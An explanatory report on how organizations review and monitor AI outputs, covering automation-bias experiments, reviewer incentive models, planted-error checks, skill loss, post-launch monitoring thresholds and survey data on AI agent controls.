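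The government at the time celebrated the scheme as a triumph of technology, but honest overconfidence only partly explains what happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that officials knew of advice from the Department of Social Services that using averages to decide what people were entitled to was unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the department's officers while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared four of the six people it investigated.

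In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, completed the first serious outside check of Robodebt and concluded that the scheme was operating in line with the law. The commission found that a second official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

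The ministers who approved Robodebt and the Ombudsman who examined it may well have believed it was sound, while some of the people informing them knew it was not. A more careful estimate of the error rate would not have solved that problem. Leaders can protect themselves by getting test results directly from whoever ran the test, instead of through managers whose budgets depend on the results.

### Klarna and Ford

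Commercial companies have also cut staff after expressing confidence in AI, and some have partly reversed the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its customer-service chatbot could do the work of hundreds of agents. Qi and Wang recount that the company later brought people back, saying it needed to combine the chatbot's speed with human empathy and good service. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.

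That explanation points to cost-cutting as much as to over-trust. Klarna's original claim was about how much work the chatbot could handle, and the company could have made it while knowing that some answers would be worse. The people the chatbot replaced had been answering customers themselves, so the case is about how much work to automate and only indirectly about how much AI output to review.

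Ford is a clearer case of mistaken belief. It relied on automated checks, then returned experienced engineers to quality work. According to Illingworth, a Ford executive said the company had wrongly expected AI to deliver a high-quality product. But the savings would have been attractive whatever Ford believed about AI.

These reversals suggest that review is easier to cut than to restore, a cost that the break-even rule leaves out. In the earlier example, an office that drops review saves \$32,000 a month if the error rate is 1 percent and loses \$80,000 a month if it is 5 percent. If hiring and training new reviewers takes six months, an office that wrongly dropped review loses \$480,000 after discovering its mistake, as much as it would have saved in 15 months at the 1 percent rate. An office that is unsure can first move half of its reviewers to other work and keep checking a random sample,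 so that it can move them back quickly if errors turn out to be common.

### When less review is better

More review can also make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

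People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people using the AI 69 percent. In a study of bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it override correct answers as well as incorrect ones. The losses occurred mainly when people chose between options, and results were better when they created something, such as a text.

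The break-even rule has to include this effect. If reviewers wrongly change a share $f$ of the correct outputs, and those new errors are as costly as the old ones, review pays only when

$$p \cdot r \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot L.$$

In the example with a 5 percent error rate, review saved \$80,000 a month. If reviewers spoil 2 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they create 190 new errors costing \$76,000, and the saving shrinks to \$4,000. If they spoil 3 percent, the office loses money on review.

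The meta-analysis is therefore a good argument against having people check every output of a system that outperforms them at the task. It is a weaker argument against sending selected cases to people, because in most of the experiments people worked with the AI on every case. The studies also mostly measured average performance. A reviewer who makes a few harmless mistakes but stops one dangerous prescription could lower average accuracy and still be worth paying. In some settings the law requires human oversight whether or not it improves accuracy.

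The studies date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it probably does better alone on more tasks now. Organizations that added reviewers to an earlier model therefore have reason to check whether those reviewers still help. They can keep the AI's original output alongside the reviewed version and ask an expert to judge only the cases where the two differ. In the example where reviewers spoil 2 percent of correct outputs, they change 540 outputs a month, improving 350 and making 190 worse. At \$400 per error, the reviewers must prevent at least 150 more errors than they introduce to cover their \$60,000 cost, and they prevent 160 more.

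## Keeping reviewers attentive to a system that is usually right

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how carefully they check, and they have little reason to check carefully when the system is almost always right. An office that buys a better system and keeps the same reviewers can therefore end up with a much lower catch rate. The break-even rule for human review does not account for this, because it uses a fixed catch rate, such as 70 percent.

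### Why reviewers stop looking

Suppose a reviewer is given 100 AI-written letters to check each day, and 5 of them contain an error. Comparing a letter with the case file takes five minutes, while accepting it takes one click. Most checks turn up nothing, so the work is tedious, and a reviewer who accepts all 100 letters without checking will still be right 95 times.

Accepting can be a rational choice even for someone who is better at the task than the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. The AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$. The person gains $\gamma$ from a right answer, loses $\beta$ from a wrong one, and spends effort worth $\lambda$ to work out an answer. They accept the AI's answer when

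$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

A reviewer who earns \$1 for a right answer, loses \$1 for a wrong one and would pay 20 cents to avoid the effort of checking will accept answers from any AI that is at most 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. Higher stakes or easier checking would change this behavior, but a course on the AI's limits would not, because the reviewer already knows how accurate it is.

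The change in behavior can be sudden. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a tiny difference in ability can separate a worker who does a task by hand from one who gives it to the AI and checks nothing. If real workers behave like this, a manager may see no gradual decline to warn them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. Participants who viewed AI favorably also corrected fewer errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the system's reasons doesn't reliably reduce this deference.

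An older experiment tested directly whether better AI makes people check less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications and judge whether each candidate's math ability was above a threshold. The candidates' real test results supplied the right answers. Some recruiters got an AI system that was right 85 percent of the time, others got one that was right 75 percent of the time, and two more groups got a perfect system or none. The recruiters who got a system knew how accurate it was, practiced with it and could earn a bonus of up to \$20 for correct answers.

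The recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application, accepted its recommendations more readily and made less accurate decisions. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. This is good evidence that a justified belief in a system's accuracy can reduce checking enough to outweigh the benefit of using a better system, at least for this task.

AI reviewers respond to a stated error rate in a similar way. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model checked drafts of financial statements and could look up the true figures one at a time. Each time the stated error rate doubled, the model looked up about 1.5 more figures per statement. It caught 32 percent of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48 percent when it could look up three, and all of them when it could look up nine.

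Reviewers can also miss more errors without trying any less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss things that rarely appear. The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The software made fewer false matches at stricter settings, but at the strictest setting reviewers' detection rate for the remaining ones fell by more than half, probably because those pairs looked more alike. Detection rates also varied considerably between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a buyer can't predict reviewers' detection rate from the software's accuracy.

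### What experiments on professionals found

Researchers usually test for automation bias by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how often people follow them. Several recent studies have done this with health professionals.

In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating its output critically. Half got error-free suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group averaged 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's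 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from following bad advice and how much from missing good advice.

A study by Biro and colleagues, also from 2025, is closer to everyday review work. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to fix a given error, which implies a catch rate of 25 to 35 percent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that they caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The physicians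 sent only 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, so in roughly three cases out of ten they changed the draft but left the error in. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The largest effect comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

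*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy much less than in the mammogram study. Participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but the comparison is loose because the two studies had different tasks and participants.

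*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. People in both samples rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Automation bias appeared in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. The experiment didn't cover errors that people miss because the AI fails to mention them, as when sepsis goes unnoticed because no alert appeared. Another null result comes from Dutch civil servants, who followed an algorithm's score less often than a consultant's.

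*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks that fit their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from a lack of incentive to check carefully. That explanation doesn't fit the radiologists or the primary care physicians, who were doing close to their normal work, although they were working in simulations, where mistakes harm no patients.

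Some of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to follow advice from anyone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A hospital that replaced its AI with a human adviser might therefore have a similar problem.

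In the three medical studies with large effects, the AI was wrong in 22 to 50 percent of cases, a far higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept. These studies show that professionals often accept wrong advice, but not how the share of errors they catch changes as errors become rarer. A system that errs once in 200 cases would build more trust than ten correct mammogram readings did, so reviewers could catch an even smaller share of its errors. This is an inference, and only the recruiter study among these experiments on professionals compared better and worse AI.

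### Why paying for accuracy gets more expensive

If reviewers lack a reason to check, an organization could pay them for getting the right result. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

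In a simple case, a reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1. The reviewer catches a share $e$ of the AI's errors, and the effort costs them $e^2/2$ per output. If the AI errs with probability $p$, the final output is right with probability $1 - p(1-e)$. An employer who pays a reward $R$ for each right output gives the reviewer an expected gain of

$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}.$$

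More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate $Rp$ and the cost of effort at the rate $e$. The reviewer increases effort until these rates are equal, at $e = Rp$. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to pay $R = 0.5/p$, which is 10 when the AI errs 5 percent of the time and 100 when it errs 0.5 percent.

Most of this money goes to outputs that the AI got right by itself. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output, but the employer pays an average of 9.75 in the first case and 99.75 in the second. Fining reviewers for missed errors would be far cheaper, but the fine would have to be 100 in the second case, or 800 times what the effort costs. Few people would take a job with that fine, and the model rules out negative pay.

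Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to the number of right outputs, it has to grow at least as fast as $1/p$. They also show that under any rule that depends only on which outputs were right, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy, pay for risk-neutral workers has to grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, so it still has no upper limit as errors become rare. Spot checks don't solve the problem because a randomly chosen output from a very accurate system is almost certain to be right whether or not anyone reviewed it. But the $\log(1/p)$ minimum grows slowly, rising by 77 percent when the error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, while the $1/p$ minimum rises tenfold.

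The general proof covers a fixed pay rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do better for a while by paying for error-free batches. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a bonus of about 165 for 200 outputs without a mistake also makes an effort of 0.5 worthwhile, and costs the employer only about 0.5 per output on average. But the batches have to keep growing as the AI improves, and the reviewer loses the whole bonus by missing one error. The employer also has to find out whether all 200 outputs were right, even though it hired the reviewer to check them.

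These models assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. A nurse also cares about patients, and an engineer might fear being blamed for a collapse, so real reviewers probably won't stop checking just because the bonus is too small. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the contracting model doesn't measure how much those norms help.

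Organizations may respond by lowering their standards. According to Wharton, rational leaders may delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents another formal model, in which AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. Motivating workers to be careful then costs more, so some firms switch to low-paid jobs that require little care, even when careful work would create more value overall.

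An organization can also change which cases reviewers see. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025), people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate those cases and give people only the uncertain ones. In the earlier office example, with an overall error rate of 5 percent and 80 percent of the errors in the least confident fifth of cases, if reviewers see only that fifth, 20 percent of the outputs they see will be wrong, and the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 falls from 10 to 2.5. This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong.

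### Planting cases with known errors

Yin and colleagues propose making the reviewer's reward independent of the AI's error rate. In a small share $\rho$ of cases, the employer replaces the AI's output with one it knows is wrong, and the reviewer earns a bonus $b$ for correcting it. Reviewers know that planted cases exist but not which ones, so skipping any check could cost them a bonus.

In the simple case, each unit of extra effort now raises expected pay by $\rho b$, so the reviewer chooses $e = \rho b$. If 5 percent of cases are planted and the bonus is 10, effort is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, whatever the AI's error rate. The reviewer then corrects half of the planted cases, and bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per case reviewed.

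| AI's error rate | Reward per right output for an effort of 0.5 | Average pay per output | Bonus per corrected planted case | Average bonus per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 99.75 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 999.75 | 10 | 0.25 |

Planted cases also measure the catch rate. If reviewers correct 70 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent.

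Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers, and an organization that tries it will face several difficulties. Reviewers who can recognize every planted case have no reason to check the others. Recognizing only some of them reduces effort less. For example, if a reviewer thinks an ordinary case has a 4 percent chance of being planted rather than 5, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and raising the bonus to 12.5 restores it.

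Real errors from the past are the hardest for reviewers to recognize as planted, because they look like the AI's own mistakes. But the organization needs a stock of them, and they may go out of date when the provider changes the model. Invented errors are easier to produce but may look artificial. When the planted error is a changed number, a small change can be within normal tolerance and test nothing, such as a dose of 5.1 milligrams instead of 5, while a large one, such as a dose of 5,000, would be obvious to someone who was barely reading.

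The employer also has to guess how reviewers will respond to money. If they value the bonus half as much as the employer expects, they will put in half the expected effort. Yin and colleagues suggest using past data or a pilot to set the amount.

Bonuses can encourage the wrong behavior too. In the simple model, reviewers never change a correct output, but a reviewer hunting for planted errors might start "correcting" good work. Holstein and colleagues saw a related problem when they paid 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned an extra 3 pence for every image they classified correctly on their own, and some participants gamed this bonus in ways that hurt performance. Another group could earn an extra 6 pence, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the results. The participants were not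 professionals, and the experiment didn't use planted errors, but it suggests that an employer should also track how often reviewers wrongly change outputs known to be correct.

In a hospital, a planted error must never reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw the case after the reviewer's decision, even if the reviewer approved it. Withdrawing it is manageable when drafted messages wait in a queue, but much harder when an agent changes live records as it works. Salaried staff may also have no bonus scheme. Their managers could use planted cases for feedback and training instead, but the proof doesn't cover that use, and it might work less well.

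The effort can still be worthwhile. The office in the earlier example reviews 10,000 cases a month at \$6 each. At a 5 percent error rate, full review saves a net \$80,000 a month if reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors. If they catch 30 percent, roughly the rate among the primary care physicians, they prevent 150 errors worth \$60,000, which equals the cost of the reviewers, so full review saves nothing.

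Suppose the office adds 500 planted cases a month. Each costs \$20 to prepare and \$6 to review, and reviewers earn \$10 for each one they catch. If the catch rate returns to 70 percent, the scheme costs \$16,500 a month and restores the \$80,000 saving. It would pay for itself even if it raised the catch rate by only about 8 points.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer may be attentive and still miss errors because they are out of practice. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that more reliable AI makes this worse, since people get fewer chances to deal with its failures. In Bauer's model, a professional works through a share $h$ of cases properly and approves the rest. Skill grows only when the professional works through a case that the AI got wrong, and it fades when they merely approve. Skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss, or $h\varphi\pi = (1-h)\gamma$,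 where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is the speed of learning and $\gamma$ is the speed of forgetting. The share of cases the professional has to work through is therefore

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}.$$

As the AI's failure rate $\pi$ falls, the share of cases $h$ that a person has to work through to stay in practice rises toward 1. With Bauer's figures, that share is 75 percent for a software developer whose AI fails 30 percent of the time and 92 percent for a radiologist whose AI fails 10 percent of the time. If the radiologist's AI failed 1 percent of the time, the share would be about 99 percent by the same formula, and the AI would save hardly any work.

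This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. Radiologists also learn from ordinary scans that they read themselves. If every such scan taught them as much as a failure does, the necessary share would be about 53 percent at any failure rate. Most jobs probably fall between these two cases. Bauer chose the parameters from published evidence but didn't estimate them from workers' skills over time. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy that could benefit from concern about the problem.

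The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. As Bauer notes, other researchers have disputed that AI caused the decline, and the paper carries a correction.

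An organization can limit the risk that its staff's skills will fade by having them do some cases from start to finish without AI. Comparing their accuracy on those cases from year to year can also show whether their skills are fading. This takes time, and an organization might reasonably decide against it if it expects never to need its staff's unaided judgment, but not if it relies on the same people to catch the AI's errors.

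### Signs of an empty review

An organization can have a reviewer for every output and still have little real oversight. Wharton warns that requiring human review without rethinking pay and accountability can create "the illusion of control without the reality." Managers can look for three signs of this problem in records they probably already have.

The first is near-total acceptance. If an AI system is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors, they should correct about 35 of every 1,000 outputs. A team that changes only 3 is missing nearly all the errors. But if the system is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, attentive reviewers would make just 3 or 4 changes per 1,000. The acceptance rate means little without a separate estimate of the error rate, or planted cases to show what reviewers let through. Frequent edits don't prove that a review works either,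 since the primary care physicians often edited a faulty draft without fixing the error.

A reviewer who approves most 300-word letters within ten seconds can't be reading them, because reading one takes more than a minute at ordinary speed. A long review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the letter, because they may have left it open during lunch. Dell'Acqua also recorded which parts of each application the recruiters opened, and an office could log whether reviewers open the case file before approving a letter.

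Short review times may reflect too much work rather than laziness. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that even motivated reviewers can handle only so many cases. If AI tools triple the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Such an agency needs more reviewers or fewer cases, since bonuses won't give its staff more time.

The third sign is that reviewers have no authority to overrule the system. The Michigan investigators, for example, had to apply the computer's own rules. Elsewhere the obstacle may be smaller, such as needing a supervisor's signature to reject an output but not to accept one. A manager can pull the last 20 outputs that reviewers rejected and check how many took effect anyway.

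## Monitoring after launch and revising the belief

Monitoring measures how a system performs for as long as the organization uses it. It can show, for example, that errors have tripled since last spring, which a careful reviewer who catches them one at a time may not notice. It is also the organization's main chance to correct a belief about the system that was wrong from the start or has since become wrong.

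### Why a launch test goes out of date

A launch test covers one version of a system on one set of cases, and the system can later get worse even if nobody alters it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists factors that can change a medical system's performance after launch, including the mix of patients, how staff record data, the hospital's other software, clinicians' behavior and the standard of care.

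Suppose an AI system that processes benefit applications mishandles 0.5 percent of routine applications and 10.5 percent of unusual ones. If 5 percent of applications are unusual, the overall error rate is 1 percent. If a new law brings in many first-time applicants and raises that share to 25 percent, the overall error rate triples to 3 percent.

The right answer can change too. When a city shortens an appeal deadline from 30 days to 21, a chatbot that still tells residents they have 30 days is wrong as soon as the change takes effect.

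A system can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital's records will then show a false alarm. A hospital that responds well to alerts could wrongly conclude that its model is getting worse.

When the underlying model is updated, the old test results no longer apply. The organization can run the new version alongside the old one for a week or two without acting on the new version's outputs, then grade both on the same cases. Researchers call this a silent or shadow-mode trial.

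### What to measure

| What to track | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample | The current error rate | A small sample can miss a rise, and a careless grader can miss errors |
| Overrides, meaning outputs that reviewers change or reject | New kinds of error, if overrides suddenly increase | A fall can mean a better system or less careful reviewers |
| Complaints | Errors that hurt people, including kinds that nobody thought to look for | People seldom complain about errors in their favor or errors they don't notice |
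| Changes in the cases | That the launch test no longer represents current work | Cases can change without affecting accuracy |
| Changes of version | That the old evidence has expired | The provider may not announce every change |

Only the random sample gives an error rate, but the other measures take little work and help the organization decide where to look more closely. If the share of messages in Spanish rises from 5 to 20 percent, staff can grade an extra hundred replies in Spanish. Incident reports add evidence about errors too rare to appear in a sample.

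There is little agreement on how large a change should cause concern, so for now each organization has to set its own threshold. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of research on medical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but thresholds for action and responses to problems were poorly standardized. Some of the reviews may draw on the same studies, so their agreement may be weaker support for monitoring than it appears.

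### How many outputs to check each week

If the benefits office grades 100 randomly chosen outputs a week, it should find about 1 error in a normal week and about 3 after the error rate triples. Chance makes these counts overlap, so the office has to choose a number of errors at which it will investigate. The probability of finding at least $k$ errors among $n$ outputs, when the true error rate is $p$, is

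$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The table compares three alarms.

| Outputs checked | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 3% | Chance of a false alarm if it is still 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a week | 4 errors | 35% | 2% |
| 500 in a week | 10 errors | 93% | 3% |
| 100 a week, added up over four weeks | 9 errors | 85% | 2% |

With 100 outputs a week, the office waits almost three weeks on average for an alarm after the error rate rises, and about 18 percent of the time it waits more than four weeks. With 500 outputs a week, it almost always gets the alarm in the first week. A weekly false alarm rate of 2 percent means about one false alarm a year, so if the error rate jumps once a year, about half of all alarms will be false.

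Whether the larger sample is worth its cost depends on how much an error costs. Suppose the office handles 10,000 cases a month, nobody reviews cases outside the sample, and careful grading costs \$20 per output. Grading 500 outputs a week instead of 100 costs an extra \$8,000 a week, or about \$416,000 a year. If each error costs \$400, an increase in the error rate from 1 to 3 percent costs about \$18,000 a week, and detecting it 1.8 weeks sooner saves about \$32,000. The larger sample would be justified only if the error rate rose this much 13 times a year. If each error costs \$5,000, one such increase a year would nearly justify it.

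An office whose errors do little harm can get more from the small sample by also checking the total for the last four weeks. Over four weeks, the weekly alarm has an 82 percent chance of detecting the rise, about the same as a single alarm on the total. But its chance of at least one false alarm is 7 percent, compared with 2 percent for the total. The weekly alarm is still worth keeping because it reacts faster to a large jump.

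If graders notice only a third of the errors, a true error rate of 3 percent looks like 1 percent, and the weekly alarm goes off no more often than in a normal week. The office should therefore not take its error counts from reviewers who approve most letters in ten seconds.

How much an office monitors its system depends on how likely it believes the error rate is to change. An office can be right that its system makes errors in 1 percent of cases today and still monitor too little because it assumes the rate won't change.

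### When experience never settles the question

Long experience with a system may not reveal whether it is any good. In many jobs, people find out whether a system was right only if they act on the case. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but one who decides against it may never find out.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan analyze this problem mathematically. In their model, an overseer doesn't know at first whether a machine judges cases better or worse than they do. Because the stakes are high, the overseer makes the best choice in each case instead of experimenting. They see whether the machine was right after every action and revise their belief, but learn nothing when they don't act.

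They prove that this learning can fail in two ways. If few cases call for action, the overseer may never settle on whether the machine is better, even when it is. If many cases call for action, the overseer may become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better.

Suppose a city's system flags buildings that may be dangerous, and an inspector must visit a building to find out whether it is. A good system flags 90 percent of dangerous buildings and 10 percent of safe ones, while a bad system flags 70 percent of dangerous buildings and 20 percent of safe ones. The inspector's accuracy falls between the two. The inspector knows these figures but not which system the city bought.

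Suppose the city bought the good system, and 100 of its 1,000 buildings are dangerous. An inspector who trusts the system visits the 180 buildings it flags and finds 90 dangerous and 90 safe. Each dangerous building multiplies the odds that the system is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each safe one multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Since the inspector finds equal numbers of each, the odds fall and the inspector loses trust in the system. The best evidence for the system is the 810 safe buildings it correctly did not flag, but nobody visits those.

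The distrustful inspector then returns to visiting buildings that look suspicious to them. On these visits they see cases where the system correctly gave the all-clear as well as cases where it raised a flag, so the evidence is balanced again and their trust recovers. Once their trust is high enough, they go back to visiting only flagged buildings, and the cycle repeats.

Now suppose the city bought the bad system and 600 of the 1,000 buildings are dangerous. The system flags 420 dangerous buildings and 80 safe ones. The inspector's trust grows because more than five out of six visits confirm the flag, and nobody visits the 180 dangerous buildings that the system missed. An inspector who happened to distrust the system early on could have discovered that it was bad.

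While the inspector trusts the system, the average change per building in the logarithm of the odds that the system is good is

$$d\,a\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.7} + (1-d)\,f\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.2},$$

where $d$ is the share of buildings that are dangerous, and $a$ and $f$ are the shares of dangerous and safe buildings that the system actually flags. For the good system, this is negative when fewer than about 23 percent of buildings are dangerous, which produces the endless wavering. For the bad system, it is positive when more than about 44 percent are dangerous, which makes lasting over-trust possible.

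Starting out more skeptical of the machine doesn't solve the problem. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider an overseer who gives the machine's mistakes extra weight. Enough extra weight keeps the overseer from permanently trusting a worse machine, but it can also lead them to permanently reject a better one. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* points out that people who keep overriding a good system may not be prejudiced against machines. They may have seen an unrepresentative set of its results.

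*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* derives these failures mathematically, without observing real overseers. The failures also depend on the overseer ignoring cases where the truth never came out. An inspector could learn something from the number of flags alone, since the good system flags 180 of the first 1,000 buildings and the bad one would flag 250. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who uses all this information correctly does learn the truth. But the inspector would have to know how many buildings are dangerous and how accurate each kind of system is, and few organizations have these figures.

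### How random checks break the trap

The learning failures also disappear if the overseer sees the truth in every case. De Véricourt and Gurkan don't model random checks, but the same reasoning should apply to them, because a random sample contains the same mix of cases in smaller numbers.

Suppose the inspector visits 50 of the first 1,000 buildings at random, whether or not the system flagged them. A typical sample will include about 40 safe buildings that the system did not flag, four or five dangerous ones that it flagged, and about as many false alarms. There is also about a 40 percent chance that the sample includes a dangerous building the system missed. Each unflagged safe building multiplies the odds that the system is good by only 0.9/0.8, but there are so many of them that the whole sample raises the odds about ninefold.

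The inspector has to keep the random visits separate from the 180 that the system prompted. If they simply add the two groups together, the false alarms will still outweigh everything else. They can judge the system by the random visits alone, or count each random visit to an unflagged building as 20 visits, because only one in 20 of those buildings got a visit.

Doctors can't order biopsies at random, but a hospital can follow up a random sample of the patients who weren't biopsied and find out a year later how many had cancer. An employer that screens job applicants with AI can interview a few of those the system rejected.

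### What health systems do after launch

Health systems seem to put more effort into approving AI tools than into checking them afterwards. About 50 people, including health executives, faculty and sponsors, discussed this at a meeting in Los Angeles in July 2026. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost all health systems now review tools before launch, but that answers are less clear about who checks a tool eighteen months later.

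The discussion suggests that cost matters at least as much as overconfidence. One leader's health system had bought AI tools that move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The tools worked, but each brought permanent training and compliance costs, and every missed notification could have legal consequences. The business case for buying the tools had included none of these costs. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, said that every new AI tool adds to the maintenance bill, while payments to hospitals haven't risen to cover it. McCaney expects hospitals to choose providers partly by how well they monitor their own products.

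This was a conversation among people interested in the subject, so it can't show how common weak follow-up is. In the national survey for 2024, 58 percent of hospitals with predictive AI said they monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after launch. Hospitals that want to do better have few examples to copy. The review of 18 studies by El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from systems in live use, and most of it came from wealthy countries and radiology. It also found that monitoring was easier to act on when the organization had already decided who would respond to a problem and how.

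### What companies with AI agents say they monitor

In December 2026, the consulting firm EY (2026) published its first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 percent said their organization let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6 percent of organizations had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. At least 35 percent therefore let agents make or approve such decisions without this chain of control.

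| What leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Agents can start financial transactions | 21% |
| Agents can sign and carry out contracts | 19% |
| Can stop an agent or cut off its access immediately | 65% |
| Oversee most or all agents in real time | 52% |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% |

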